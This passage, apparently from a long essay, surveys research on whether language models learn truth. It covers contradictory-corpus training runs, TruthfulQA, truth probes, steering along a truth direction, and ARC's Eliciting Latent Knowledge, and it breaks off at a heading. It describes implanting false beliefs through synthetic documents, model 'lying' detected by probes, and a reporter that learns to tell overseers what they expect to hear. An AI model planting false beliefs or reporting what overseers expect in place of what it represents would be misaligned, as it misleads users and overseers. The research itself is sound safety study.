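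Karpowicz derives similar results for components that issue probabilities and for a simplified transformer. Suppose two components give the outcome that actually occurs probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Their average forecast, 0.7, has a loss of 0.36, which is better than the 0.40 average of their separate losses. Karpowicz counts a difference like this as excess confidence, but it doesn't make the answer false. In the transformer, the size of the gap depends on how the analyst divides the network into components, although the output is the same however it is divided. The title "Impossibility of hallucination control" is therefore misleading for readers who take hallucination to mean falsehood, and Karpowicz himself says that the theorem doesn't prove any output incorrect.

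His more practical proposal is to check whether a given body of evidence entails an answer. Like Bouyamourn, he distinguishes this from checking whether the answer is true. He points out that a checker that could settle every possible claim would have to be able to determine everything the evidence entails. This is easy if the evidence is a list of train times. But if it includes the axioms of Peano arithmetic, the checker would have to decide whether any given arithmetical statement is a theorem, which Church and Turing proved no program can do.

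## What models learn from text that contradicts itself

Any algebra student can simplify 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x to 2x + 15, so the limits that Church and Turing proved don't affect a question like this. Suppose a model's training text gives the right answer half the time and a wrong one the other half. If the model still gives the right one more often, frequency can't explain it, and something else in its training must favour truth.

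Konstantin Krestnikov tested what models learn from contradictory text in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, which covers more than 500 training runs, most of them on mathematics that contradicts itself. He published the first version in March 2026. By the fourth version, in November, he had withdrawn several of the first version's claims because they rested on a misleading test.

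### One right solution and one wrong one

Krestnikov's main corpus contains 5,000 problems, each with one right solution and one wrong one. In some runs, the wrong solution contained a plausible random mistake, such as ending with 2x + 11. In others, the wrong solutions for each type of problem all contained the same mistake. For example, applying the false rule a(b + c) = ab + c to that problem gives 2x + 5. These errors are coherent, meaning they all follow from one false rule.

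To measure a model's preference, Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that his error generator could have produced for a problem and calculated

share = p(right solution) / (p(right solution) + total p of all the wrong solutions)

A model that only matches frequencies gives the right solution a probability of 0.5 and the wrong ones a combined 0.5, whether there are two possible mistakes or twenty.

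The table shows the average percentage for networks of four sizes. In the second corpus, each problem came with either a right solution or a wrong one, but not both.

| Parameters | Random errors, main corpus | Random errors, second corpus | Coherent errors, second corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 50.2 | 47.3 |
| 12 million | 31.6 | 57.6 | 49.2 |
| 26 million | 44.1 | 59.0 | 50.0 |
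| 86 million | 59.0 | 59.4 | 50.1 |

At 86 million parameters, the right solution had an advantage of about nine points over random errors in both corpora. Smaller models trained on the main corpus showed no preference for the right solution, while those trained on the second preferred it from 12 million parameters up. Against coherent errors in the main corpus, the right solution got the higher probability in 43.5% to 48.8% of comparisons. The shares below 50% don't show that the models preferred the false rule, because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and a shorter string tends to get a higher probability since the model has fewer tokens to predict.

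The 18.6% doesn't show a preference for falsehood either, because a network that hasn't learned algebra spreads its probability over wrong answers whatever text it was trained on. When Krestnikov trained networks on right solutions only, the share should have been 100%, but it was 64% for the smallest network and 99.7% for the largest of the four. The small networks could therefore have a weak preference for the truth that the measurements didn't detect.

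He later trained networks of a newer design, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and tested them on problems that weren't in their training data. The share was 54.5% to 56.8% against random errors and 49.3% to 50.7% against coherent ones. A network of the older design with 413 million parameters scored only 51.2% against random errors, so the preference may depend partly on the architecture.

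The result for coherent errors is unsurprising. If half the solutions use a(b + c) = ab + ac and half use a(b + c) = ab + c, the two rules are equally common and about equally easy to learn, and someone who had never seen algebra couldn't tell from the solutions which was right. They could find out by counting tiles, since two rows of 3 + 4 tiles contain 14 tiles, not 10, but the corpus contains no such counts.

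### How the pairwise test misled

Researchers usually test whether a model prefers correct solutions by comparing the right solution with a single wrong one. On that test, the 86-million-parameter network preferred the right solution in 87.4% of pairs, which looks like a strong preference for the truth.

Suppose there are five possible mistakes and the model can't predict which will occur. If it only matches frequencies, it assigns a probability of 50% to the right solution and 10% to each mistake. The right solution is then five times as likely as any mistake it is compared with, although right and wrong solutions are equally likely overall. In the main corpus, even the networks whose share showed no bias toward right or wrong solutions chose the right one in 72% to 89% of pairs.

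The first version of the paper attributed the apparent preference to compression. The rules of algebra take up little space, whereas a network has to store random mistakes separately, so training might favour the truth. *Learning Is Forgetting; LLM Training as Lossy Compression* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) supports the general idea that training compresses text. It finds that pretraining brings models close to the best possible compression for predicting text, but it doesn't test whether the compressed content is true.

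If compression caused the preference for truth, that preference should grow as the false system becomes more complicated. Krestnikov tested this by choosing at random among several false rules. Going from one false rule to two raised the score on the pairwise test by about 32 points, but the truth's share of the probability stayed at 48%, and with ten rules it fell to 39%. The extra rules had only split the false half of the probability into smaller pieces. He therefore withdrew the claim that the preference grows with the false system's complexity. He also withdrew the claims that models favour coherent errors over the truth and that they prefer the truth at every size. Compression still motivates his experiments, but he no longer claims to have measured it as a mechanism.

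Another test of the compression idea found an exception, in which training favoured the truth over a coherent falsehood. Krestnikov built false rules that required the network to store 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. The simplest rule should have been the hardest to reject, but the correct solution scored above 50% against it at every network size, from 62.6% in the smallest network to 55.6% at 86 million parameters. He leaves open which property of the rule made the difference.

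### Predictable errors and common ones

An error's predictability seems to matter more than its complexity. In a further experiment, each wrong answer to a multiplication problem was the right answer plus an offset. When Krestnikov drew the wrong answers at random, the right answer's share was 54.9% at 474 million parameters. When one digit of the problem determined the offset, the share fell to 43.4%. The gap was about as large at 3.08 billion parameters.

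The models may have become less confident about multiplication without adopting the false system, and the data Krestnikov saved can't rule this out. The right answer still had 65% of the probability when compared with only the wrong answer that the digit selected.

Frequent errors also affect networks less when they are random than when they follow a coherent false rule. When 60% of solutions followed such a rule, the smallest networks preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, they preferred it in 90%. The pairwise test is fair here because there is only one false answer. With random errors, an 86-million-parameter network trained on four wrong solutions for every right one gave the right one a share of 36%, compared with the 20% that matching frequencies would give.

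Krestnikov found the same weakness on Wikipedia text. When he replaced names by one fixed scheme in half the paragraphs, the networks preferred the original paragraph in only 46% to 49% of pairs. In another corpus, he tied the false rule to checks in other kinds of problem, and the smallest networks then preferred the right solution in 71% of pairs, up from 47%. This is the most encouraging result for the common-cause argument, but he measured it only with the pairwise test, so part of the gain may be the same illusion as before.

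### Popular misconceptions

Misconceptions that many people share are more like coherent errors than random ones. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. They called a model's wrong answer an "imitative falsehood" if the model's training text made that answer likely. For example, the largest GPT-3 model answered that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck.

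"TruthfulQA: Measuring How Models Mimic Human Falsehoods" tested models on questions that some people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones in the same family, as we would expect if the larger models had learned the misconceptions better.

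Two features of the test made this trend look worse than it was. For over half the questions, Lin and colleagues tested candidates on GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently answered correctly. They also counted an answer as truthful if it avoided saying anything false, so the smallest GPT-3 model could score as truthful by answering the mirror question with "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative.

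The trend has since reversed. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) reports that scores now seem to rise with size even for base models, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024 and since overtaken, was probably close to the human level. Base models still scored well below chatbots of similar general ability, which suggests that post-training accounts for much of the improvement. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, September 2026) describes current models as approaching the human baseline.

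These scores are less informative than they look. Namjoo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers, such as length and number of negations. It picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the questions, mostly because the true answer to a question about a myth often contains "no" or "not". An earlier multiple-choice version was even easier to exploit. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on it with the questions hidden. The questions have also been public since 2021, so current models may have been trained on them and their answers.

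Even without these problems, the improvement wouldn't show that models can detect misconceptions on their own. Reliable sources had already corrected most of these myths in writing, so a model could do well by giving more weight to an encyclopaedia than to a forum. That is useful, but it requires the model to identify which sources are more reliable.

### Inferring who is writing

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models learn to tell true statements from false ones by grouping writers. Reliable sources share features such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts, and a model that detects these features can predict what such a source would write on another topic. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) supports part of this idea with a one-layer network.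 If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, telling them apart lowers the network's loss.

Joshi and colleagues looked for such groups in Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model. They used a probe to predict whether Alpaca would answer a TruthfulQA question truthfully, based on its internal states after the question but before it began to answer. The probe's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was about 65%, better than guessing but far from reliable.

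They then trained Alpaca on true answers to most of the questions and tested it on the rest. The proportion of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers instead lowered it to 10%. Since the questions concern unrelated facts, the researchers argue that Alpaca had learned to answer as a reliable or an unreliable writer would.

Alpaca may also have learned the simpler rule that the right answer to these questions is often "no". The six-feature classifier shows how serious this risk is. Joshi and colleagues mention the risk and therefore used a separate set of misconceptions. On that set, training on true answers raised truthfulness only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31%. This is good evidence that a model can learn a general tendency to repeat misconceptions, but weaker evidence that it can learn one to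 tell the truth.

A second experiment used invented arithmetic. Each operator had two meanings, so that "3 op 2" might be 5 to one writer and 1 to another, and the researchers chose at random which meaning to call true. Some writers nearly always used the true meanings, and others nearly always used the false ones. A small network trained on their equations was then tested on new writers who had used only three of the four operators. If a new writer had used the true meaning for those three, the network predicted the true meaning for the fourth. When the original writers were each right about different operators, this pattern disappeared.

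Probes could recover both the true and the false answer from the network's internal states, regardless of who was writing. This suggests that the network computed both answers and then output the one that fit the writer.

The network learned which writers agreed with each other. It can't have learned which were right, because the researchers assigned the label "true" at random. It would have learned the same thing with the labels swapped. Flat-Earthers also agree with one another and share a style, so a model would still need text about actual results to work out which group to trust.

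### Implanting false facts

In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues tested how easily a consistent set of documents can replace something a model already knows. They used 24 false facts, including that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). For each one, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, describing a world in which the false fact was true. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web texts and trained Llama 3.3, a chatbot with 70 billion parameters, on the mixture.

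The resulting model also used the false temperature when it wrote software for a smart oven or answered questions about safety in commercial kitchens. It usually still gave that temperature when the researchers told it that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, or when another model argued against the claim for four turns. Longer reasoning didn't help much either. A 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 wrote that 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F.

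Falsehoods that conflicted with a lot of other knowledge were more fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues also trained probes to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. The probes caught most of the falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about plausible earlier events.

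Stating a false fact in the prompt produced a much weaker belief, which the model often abandoned when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that one round of training on documents that each began with a different false fact made a model more inclined to accept new false facts from its prompt. The effect was still growing as the researchers added training facts.

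These experiments support the sceptics' claim that consistent text can make a model believe something false. They don't show what happens when a model learns from true and false documents under equal conditions, because the false ones came last and were concentrated together. The model's belief in the false gravity law was fragile, which also fits the common-cause argument, since that law contradicts far more of what the model has read than a false baking temperature for cake does.

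### From small models to large ones

Krestnikov's largest network has 3.08 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-3's 175 billion, and was trained on less than half of its corpus. His 86-million-parameter networks never completed a multi-step arithmetic problem correctly. The nine-point advantage over random errors is therefore a poor guide to how strongly a leading model would favor the truth.

His finding about coherent errors is more likely to carry over, at least for text like his. The share stayed near 50% while the networks grew almost 900-fold, and a larger network can't find evidence that the corpus doesn't contain. Slocum and colleagues also found that implanting false facts works better in larger models. But real text contains many consequences of the facts it describes, and larger models may be better at using them. The reversal on TruthfulQA fits this, though changes in training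 data and post-training could also explain it.

Researchers could test this by inventing a river and adding histories of it to an ordinary pretraining corpus. Half the histories would say that the river floods in spring and half that it floods in autumn. Other documents, such as ferry timetables, harvest records and insurance claims, would fit only spring floods. Researchers would vary the number of these documents from none to thousands, and train models ranging from a hundred million to at least tens of billions of parameters. In half the runs, the documents would fit only autumn floods, to cancel out any preference for either word. Because there are only four seasons, they could add up the probabilities of all the wrong answers and avoid the flaw in the pairwise test. They would also need to save the probabilities themselves, as Krestnikov recommends for any rerun of his own experiment.

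With no records, even a perfect reasoner should stay at 50%. If the models stayed there however many records they were given, that would be strong evidence for the sceptics' view that models follow what most writers state. If the models moved towards spring as the number of records grew, and larger models needed fewer records to do so, that would directly support the common-cause argument, which has no direct support yet. The test would be harder if nine in ten histories favoured autumn.

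*Rewriting History* (2025) provides a method for this kind of study. It adds documents about a fact to the pretraining data, or removes them, and then measures whether the model learns the fact. Adding documents made learning more likely but didn't guarantee it. So if a model ignored the ferry timetables, the researchers would first have to check whether it had learned them. They should also let it write out its reasoning, since Detkov and Thomson found that models can know two facts and still miss what follows from them.

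## Reading truth from a model's internal states

Joshi and colleagues' small network computed true answers that it did not always output. If large models do something similar, their internal states may separate true statements from false ones even when their text repeats a misconception. Since 2022, researchers have used probes to look for a "truth direction" in the space of internal states, along which true and false statements separate.

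### How to build a probe

1. Collect simple statements of known truth, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Australia".
2. Feed them to the model one at a time and record its internal state at one layer, usually over the full stop, because by then the network has processed the whole sentence. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, this state is a list of 4,096 numbers.
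3. Fit a simple classifier that predicts the label "true" or "false" from those numbers.
4. Test the classifier on a topic that was not in its training data, such as chemical elements.

The last step is essential because a probe with 4,096 weights can fit almost any labels, even random ones, for fewer than 4,096 statements.

Most researchers use logistic regression as the classifier. In the version that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use, the probe subtracts the average state, multiplies each remaining number by a weight and adds up the results. It then converts the sum into a probability:

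p(true) = σ(w · (h − average h)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Here h is the internal state and w is the list of weights. A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives 0.88. Fitting adjusts w until true statements score high and false ones score low, and the resulting w is the truth direction.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, propose a simpler alternative that needs no fitting:

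direction = average state of true statements − average state of false statements

The two methods can give different directions. Suppose each state has only two numbers, and we have four statements:

| Statement | State |
|---|---|
| True, about a city | (4, 3) |
| False, about a city | (2, 3) |
| True, about an element | (−2, −3) |
| False, about an element | (−4, −3) |

Logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1), because the first number minus the second is 1 for both true statements and −1 for both false ones. The difference of means is (2, 0), which classifies poorly here because the topic affects the first number more than truth does. But adding (2, 0) to the state of either false statement gives exactly the state of its true counterpart. No multiple of (1, −1) does this. So the direction that best sorts true statements from false ones may not be the direction along which the network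 represents truth.

### Six topics and a flat Earth

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) gives a reason to expect a model's internal states to indicate whether a statement is true. A text that says "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to go on to explain that people used to believe this, while one that says "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to move on to other planets. A model can therefore predict the next sentence better if it registers whether the first one was true.

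"The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) uses 6,084 true and false statements about cities, inventions, elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. The researchers trained a small neural network to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's internal states. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, its accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama 2 7B, where guessing would give 50%. For Llama 2, accuracy ranged from 69% on elements to 92% on cities. When the researchers instead put a few labelled examples in the prompt and asked OPT directly, it got only about 54% right.

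OPT gave the sentence "The Earth is flat" a probability about 18,000 times as high as "The world is round and rotates". A sentence's probability depends heavily on its length and on how common its words are, so this doesn't mean that OPT treated a flat Earth as more likely. The classifier gave the first sentence a 3% chance of being true and the second a 62% chance, so it was using something other than the probability of the text. These examples were hand-picked, however. On 245 statements generated by OPT, the classifier's accuracy was at most 64%, or 71% after the researchers adjusted the threshold for calling a statement true.

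### Finding the direction without labels

Labels are a problem if we want to use a probe on questions that people can't answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) avoids labels by using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false.

Their method takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". It records both internal states, then subtracts the average "Yes" state from one and the average "No" state from the other, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe converts each state into a probability that the answer is right, which we can call p(yes) and p(no). Fitting then lowers this loss, averaged over many questions:

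loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. On its own, it would allow a probe that always answers 0.5, and the second term penalises that. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.05. Other pairs compare as follows:

| p(yes) | p(no) | First term | Second term | Loss |
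|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

To answer the question, the method averages p(yes) and 1 − p(no), which gives 0.85 for the first row.

The first and last rows have the same loss but give opposite answers, so the method sorts answers into two groups without establishing which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored the probe with each group taken as true and kept the better result. They point out that the word "and" could in principle show which group is true, because joining a true statement to a false one makes a false statement.

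Across ten sets of questions, the probe averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Another test put several wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The wrong answers didn't lower the accuracy of most of the other models, so the evidence that the probe can stay accurate when a model's answers get worse comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

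### Likely sentences and the word "not"

A probe that seems to detect truth might only be detecting likely text. Marks and Tegmark tested this with negated sentences. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2 70B gave "France" the highest probability of any country, even though it makes the sentence false. For negated translations such as "The Spanish word 'uno' does not mean 'floor'", the correlation between truth and probability was −0.89. They also trained probes to separate likely from unlikely endings in text that made no factual claims. On some of the sets where truth and probability conflict, those probes did worse than chance at separating true statements from false ones.

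Probes trained on true and false statements did much better, at least in the larger Llama 2 models. Probes trained only on comparisons like "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", with both "larger" and "smaller" versions, were over 95% accurate on statements about Spanish translations. The two sets of statements seem to share little except being true or false, or something closely related.

Negation still caused trouble. Other researchers had found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, which had learned from sentences without "not", failed on sentences with it. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain such failures with two directions instead of one. They approximate each internal state as

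state ≈ topic average + t × G + t × s × P

where t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s is +1 for an ordinary sentence and −1 for a negated one. G is the general truth direction. P also points from false to true for ordinary sentences, but from true to false for negated ones.

If we take the difference of means over ordinary sentences alone, we get a multiple of G + P. A true negated sentence lies at G − P from its topic average, so its score is proportional to

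(G + P) · (G − P) = |G|² − |P|²

The probe works on negated sentences if G is longer than P, fails if they are equally long, and gets the answers backwards if P is longer. Training on both affirmative and negated sentences lets researchers estimate G separately from P. The classifier in *Truth is Universal* was 94% accurate on simple statements and, according to the slides for the paper's conference version, 93.8% accurate on lies that models told in 52 more realistic scenarios.

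Poulis and colleagues later found that the balance between the two directions changes from layer to layer. In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, P was stronger, and a probe trained on ordinary sentences about cities almost always scored false negated sentences above true ones. The two directions were about equally strong at layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues had studied in a similar model, and G was stronger after that. The two-dimensional description therefore seems to fit one stage in the network's processing of a sentence, and a single direction may be enough in later layers.

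Researchers still use this method. *Social Priors* (2026) estimated G once in Qwen3-32B and applied it unchanged in 15 models. G scored the true statement higher than the false one in 94% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model. However, it detected only half of its targets in the median model when the researchers limited false alarms to 1%.

### Changing the state to change the answer

A model's internal state contains a lot of information that the model may never use. For example, a probe could probably detect a sentence's length even if length doesn't affect whether the model classifies the sentence as true. A probe's accuracy therefore shows only that the information is available. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the state and see whether the output changes, as Li, Hopkins and colleagues did with the Othello board.

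Marks and Tegmark gave Llama 2 a Spanish translation followed by "This statement is:" and measured the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE". They then added a truth direction to the internal states for false translations, or subtracted it for true ones. A score of 0 means that nothing changed, and 1 means that the model treated a false translation as confidently as a real true one, or the reverse. These are the results for the 13-billion-parameter model:

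| Direction learned from | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities, with negations | Burns and colleagues' method | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Cities, with negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

A direction learned from sentences about cities almost reversed the model's verdicts on Spanish words, which is much stronger evidence than accurate classification. As the four-statement example would lead us to expect, the difference of means was far better at reversing verdicts than logistic regression, although the two classified about equally well.

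The last row counts against this interpretation, because a direction unrelated to facts also worked fairly well. Marks and Tegmark suggest this happened because truth and probability are strongly correlated (0.95) in the translations they used. Negated translations, where the correlation is negative, would have been a harder test. An intervention can show that a direction affects the output without showing that the direction represents truth.

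Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to make models answer TruthfulQA's questions about popular misconceptions more truthfully. They trained a separate probe on each attention head, a component that gathers information from earlier tokens. Many of these probes did no better than chance, but the best one separated true from false answers with 83.3% accuracy. While the model wrote its answer, they shifted the output of the 48 most informative heads at every token:

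new output = old output + α × σ × direction

σ is the standard deviation of the head's output along the truth direction, and α sets the strength of the shift. They used the difference of means as the direction and an α of 15.

The share of truthful answers from Alpaca rose from 32.7% to 66.6%. In LLaMA-7B, the model Alpaca was built from, the difference of means raised truthfulness from 31.6% to 45.1%, while a random direction raised it only to 32.3%. The gain therefore didn't come merely from disturbing the network.

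Some of the improvement may have come from caution. Stronger shifts made the model reply "I have no comment" more often, and TruthfulQA counts that reply as truthful. On the multiple-choice version, where the model can't decline to answer, LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose only from 25.7% to 28.8%. Namjoo and colleagues later showed that true answers on TruthfulQA also contain "no" and "not" unusually often, so the direction may partly encode contradicting the question. The same shift raised accuracy on three other sets of questions by between 1.5 and 4.7 points, which suggests that the effect isn't entirely specific to TruthfulQA.

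### How a truth direction can arise

The training loss doesn't explicitly reward a truth direction, but a small one-layer network built by Ravfogel and colleagues shows how one can form anyway. Each training text has four tokens, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". The two answers, here "Paris" and "British", are both right in a true text and both random in a false one. A network that can detect from "France, Paris" that the text is true can therefore give "British" a higher probability. When there are very many possible answers, this lowers its loss by one bit per text if half the texts are true, but by only about 0.08 bits if 99% are true.

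The network learns to do this in stages:

1. It memorises the facts, so that "France" leads it to predict "Paris".
2. It learns to make matching pairs cancel. The token "France" adds a vector for Paris and subtracts one for France, while "Paris" adds a vector for France and subtracts one for Paris. For "France, Paris", the sum is close to zero. For "France, Tokyo", four vectors for France, Paris, Japan and Tokyo are left over.
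3. The network then rescales every state to the same length, as nearly all transformers do. In a true text there is little left over, so rescaling amplifies the memorised answer for "Churchill" and the network predicts "British" confidently. In a false text, the leftover vectors take up most of the length and the prediction is less certain.
4. After the rescaling, a linear probe can separate true texts from false ones. Before it, no linear probe can.

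In a version where 99% of the texts were true, the network memorised the facts within 1,000 batches of training data, but the truth direction appeared only after about 7,500. Small transformers trained on English sentences went through the same phases.

The explanation assumes that falsehoods cluster. As evidence, Ravfogel and colleagues report that two event mentions from the same news article were both labelled false about twice as often as expected by chance. I put little weight on this because such labels usually record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so "The bomb did not explode" would count as false even if it were accurate. Their test on Llama 3 8B is more convincing. When two false sentences came before a question of fact, the model assigned the correct answer a probability about 4.6 times lower than after two true ones, and shifting its internal state along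 the truth direction raised that probability again. This shows that the model is sensitive to earlier falsehoods, although it may detect them by a different mechanism from the one proposed.

The "true" answer in these experiments is the one that appears most often with each subject. If most of the texts had paired France with Lyon, the network would have formed the same kind of direction, with "France, Lyon" on the true side. The experiments therefore explain how a model can come to represent agreement with what it has memorised. Sceptics could accept this explanation without changing their view.

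### Which statements and questions a probe carries over to

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, asked how far a probe trained on simple statements generalises. They first trained probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on negated ones about the same topic, counting a success if the probe ranked true statements above false ones more often than chance:

| Model | Topics on which probes carried over to negation |
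|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 6 of 6 |

More capable models did better, and four kinds of probe gave similar results in all but the weakest models. Bao and colleagues conclude that the earlier failures on "not" came mostly from the models rather than the probes. Their standard for success was low, but if more capable models get further in their processing, the trend fits the finding that P fades as processing continues.

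In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on simple statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", though they worked less well on "or" statements for three of the six topics. They also worked on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and on the trivia questions in TriviaQA. On MMLU, they generally beat probes trained on MMLU itself. Wrong worked examples in the prompt made almost no difference, which agrees with what Burns and colleagues found in UnifiedQA.

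The researchers then used a probe to filter the model's answers to the trivia questions. Before filtering, 55.3% of the answers were right. The probe accepted about 80% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were right, which implies that only about a fifth of the rejected answers were right. The filter is useful, but more than a third of the answers it accepted were still wrong.

The probes also worked on questions about a passage in the prompt and on summaries of news articles. In these tasks, an answer counts as right if the passage supports it, even if it is false, as with the museum leaflet's outdated opening time. Since the passages were mostly accurate, supported answers were usually also true, so the results don't show whether the probes detected truth or support from the passage.

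### When the probe and the answer disagree

Several researchers had described a model as "lying" when a probe was right and the model's answer was wrong. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared probes with answers in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, both now old models, and found that such disagreements can arise in three ways.

The model often gives a wrong answer confidently while the probe is unsure, a pattern called confabulation. A probe that gives the right answer a probability of 0.55 is scored as correct, but this is hardly evidence that the model represented the right answer internally. The probes' probabilities were much better calibrated than those of the models' answers, which explains much of the probes' advantage.

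In other cases, the probe and the model are each better on different questions. If so, combining them should help, and it did. These are the percentages of correct answers for GPT-J:

| Questions | Model's answer | Probe | Weighted average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes–no questions from web searches) | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK (true and false claims) | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

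Only the remaining cases resemble lying, because the probe is confidently right while the model is confidently wrong. In the researchers' example, a model asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer gives "yes" a probability of 0.70, while the probe gives "yes" only a 0.1 chance of being correct. Such cases were common only in CREAK, where the model's answers were no more accurate than chance. Liu and colleagues think a better prompt would probably have changed that result. They call these cases "deception" to match earlier work, but don't claim that the models intended to deceive.

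The comparison also favours the probe because it learns from many labelled examples, while the model answers without any. When the researchers trained GPT-2 XL on correct answers, it beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but lost by 1.7 on BoolQ. Li and colleagues reported a 40-point gap on TruthfulQA between a probe's accuracy in classifying answers and the accuracy of the answers LLaMA-7B wrote. That comparison favours the probe too, since it only had to judge answers someone else had written, while the model had to write its own.

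### What a successful probe establishes

A successful probe shows that a simple function of the numbers at one layer separates statements that people labelled true from those they labelled false, even on topics absent from the probe's training data. The information comes from the model's training, not from the probe. When Bao and colleagues replaced Llama 3.1 8B's weights with random ones, their probes ranked a true statement about animals above a false one in 50% to 58% of pairs, compared with 100% for the trained model.

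A failed probe doesn't prove that a network lacks the information, since the network may store it in a form the probe can't read, as happened with the first linear probes of a model trained on Othello games.

Even a perfect score doesn't show which property the probe detects, because any property that matched the labels on every test statement would give the same score. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements can't separate "true" from "commonly believed". Separating them requires statements that most people get wrong.

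## Whether the internal signal is truth or what people would say

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 statements and most people are right about 990 of them. A probe that detects only what most people believe will score 99%, while one that detects truth could score 100%. Ten mistakes in the labels could hide that difference. On sentences like "The city of Paris is in France", both probes would get the same score, because almost everyone knows the answer.

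Marks and Tegmark's negated sentences could separate truth from likely wording, but not from common belief. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) objected to the early probes because a probe may learn any property that tends to accompany truth in the training data, such as being widely believed.

### The human simulator

The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit, had already described a general version of this problem in its 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The system's internal states may contain information about the theft, but anyone watching the camera will think the diamond is safe.

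To get at this information, the owners train a second program, called the reporter, to read the system's internal states and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They can only train it on cases where they think they know the answer. Two very different reporters would do well:

- A *direct translator* finds where the system represents the diamond and reports what it finds there.
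- A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the camera would conclude and reports that.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers whenever people judge correctly. If a trick fooled the owners in 5 of 1,000 training cases, the direct translator would match 995 of their labels and the human simulator would match all 1,000. Training would then favour the human simulator, which gives the wrong answer when a thief fools the camera.

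A linear truth probe is too simple a reporter to simulate a person, but it doesn't need to if the language model already represents what people believe. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that powerful models probably do, because representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps them predict internet text. The common-cause argument also implies that models represent people's beliefs. In the story about the empty water cask, a probe might pick up either the facts or the crew's beliefs.

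### Probes that followed another speaker

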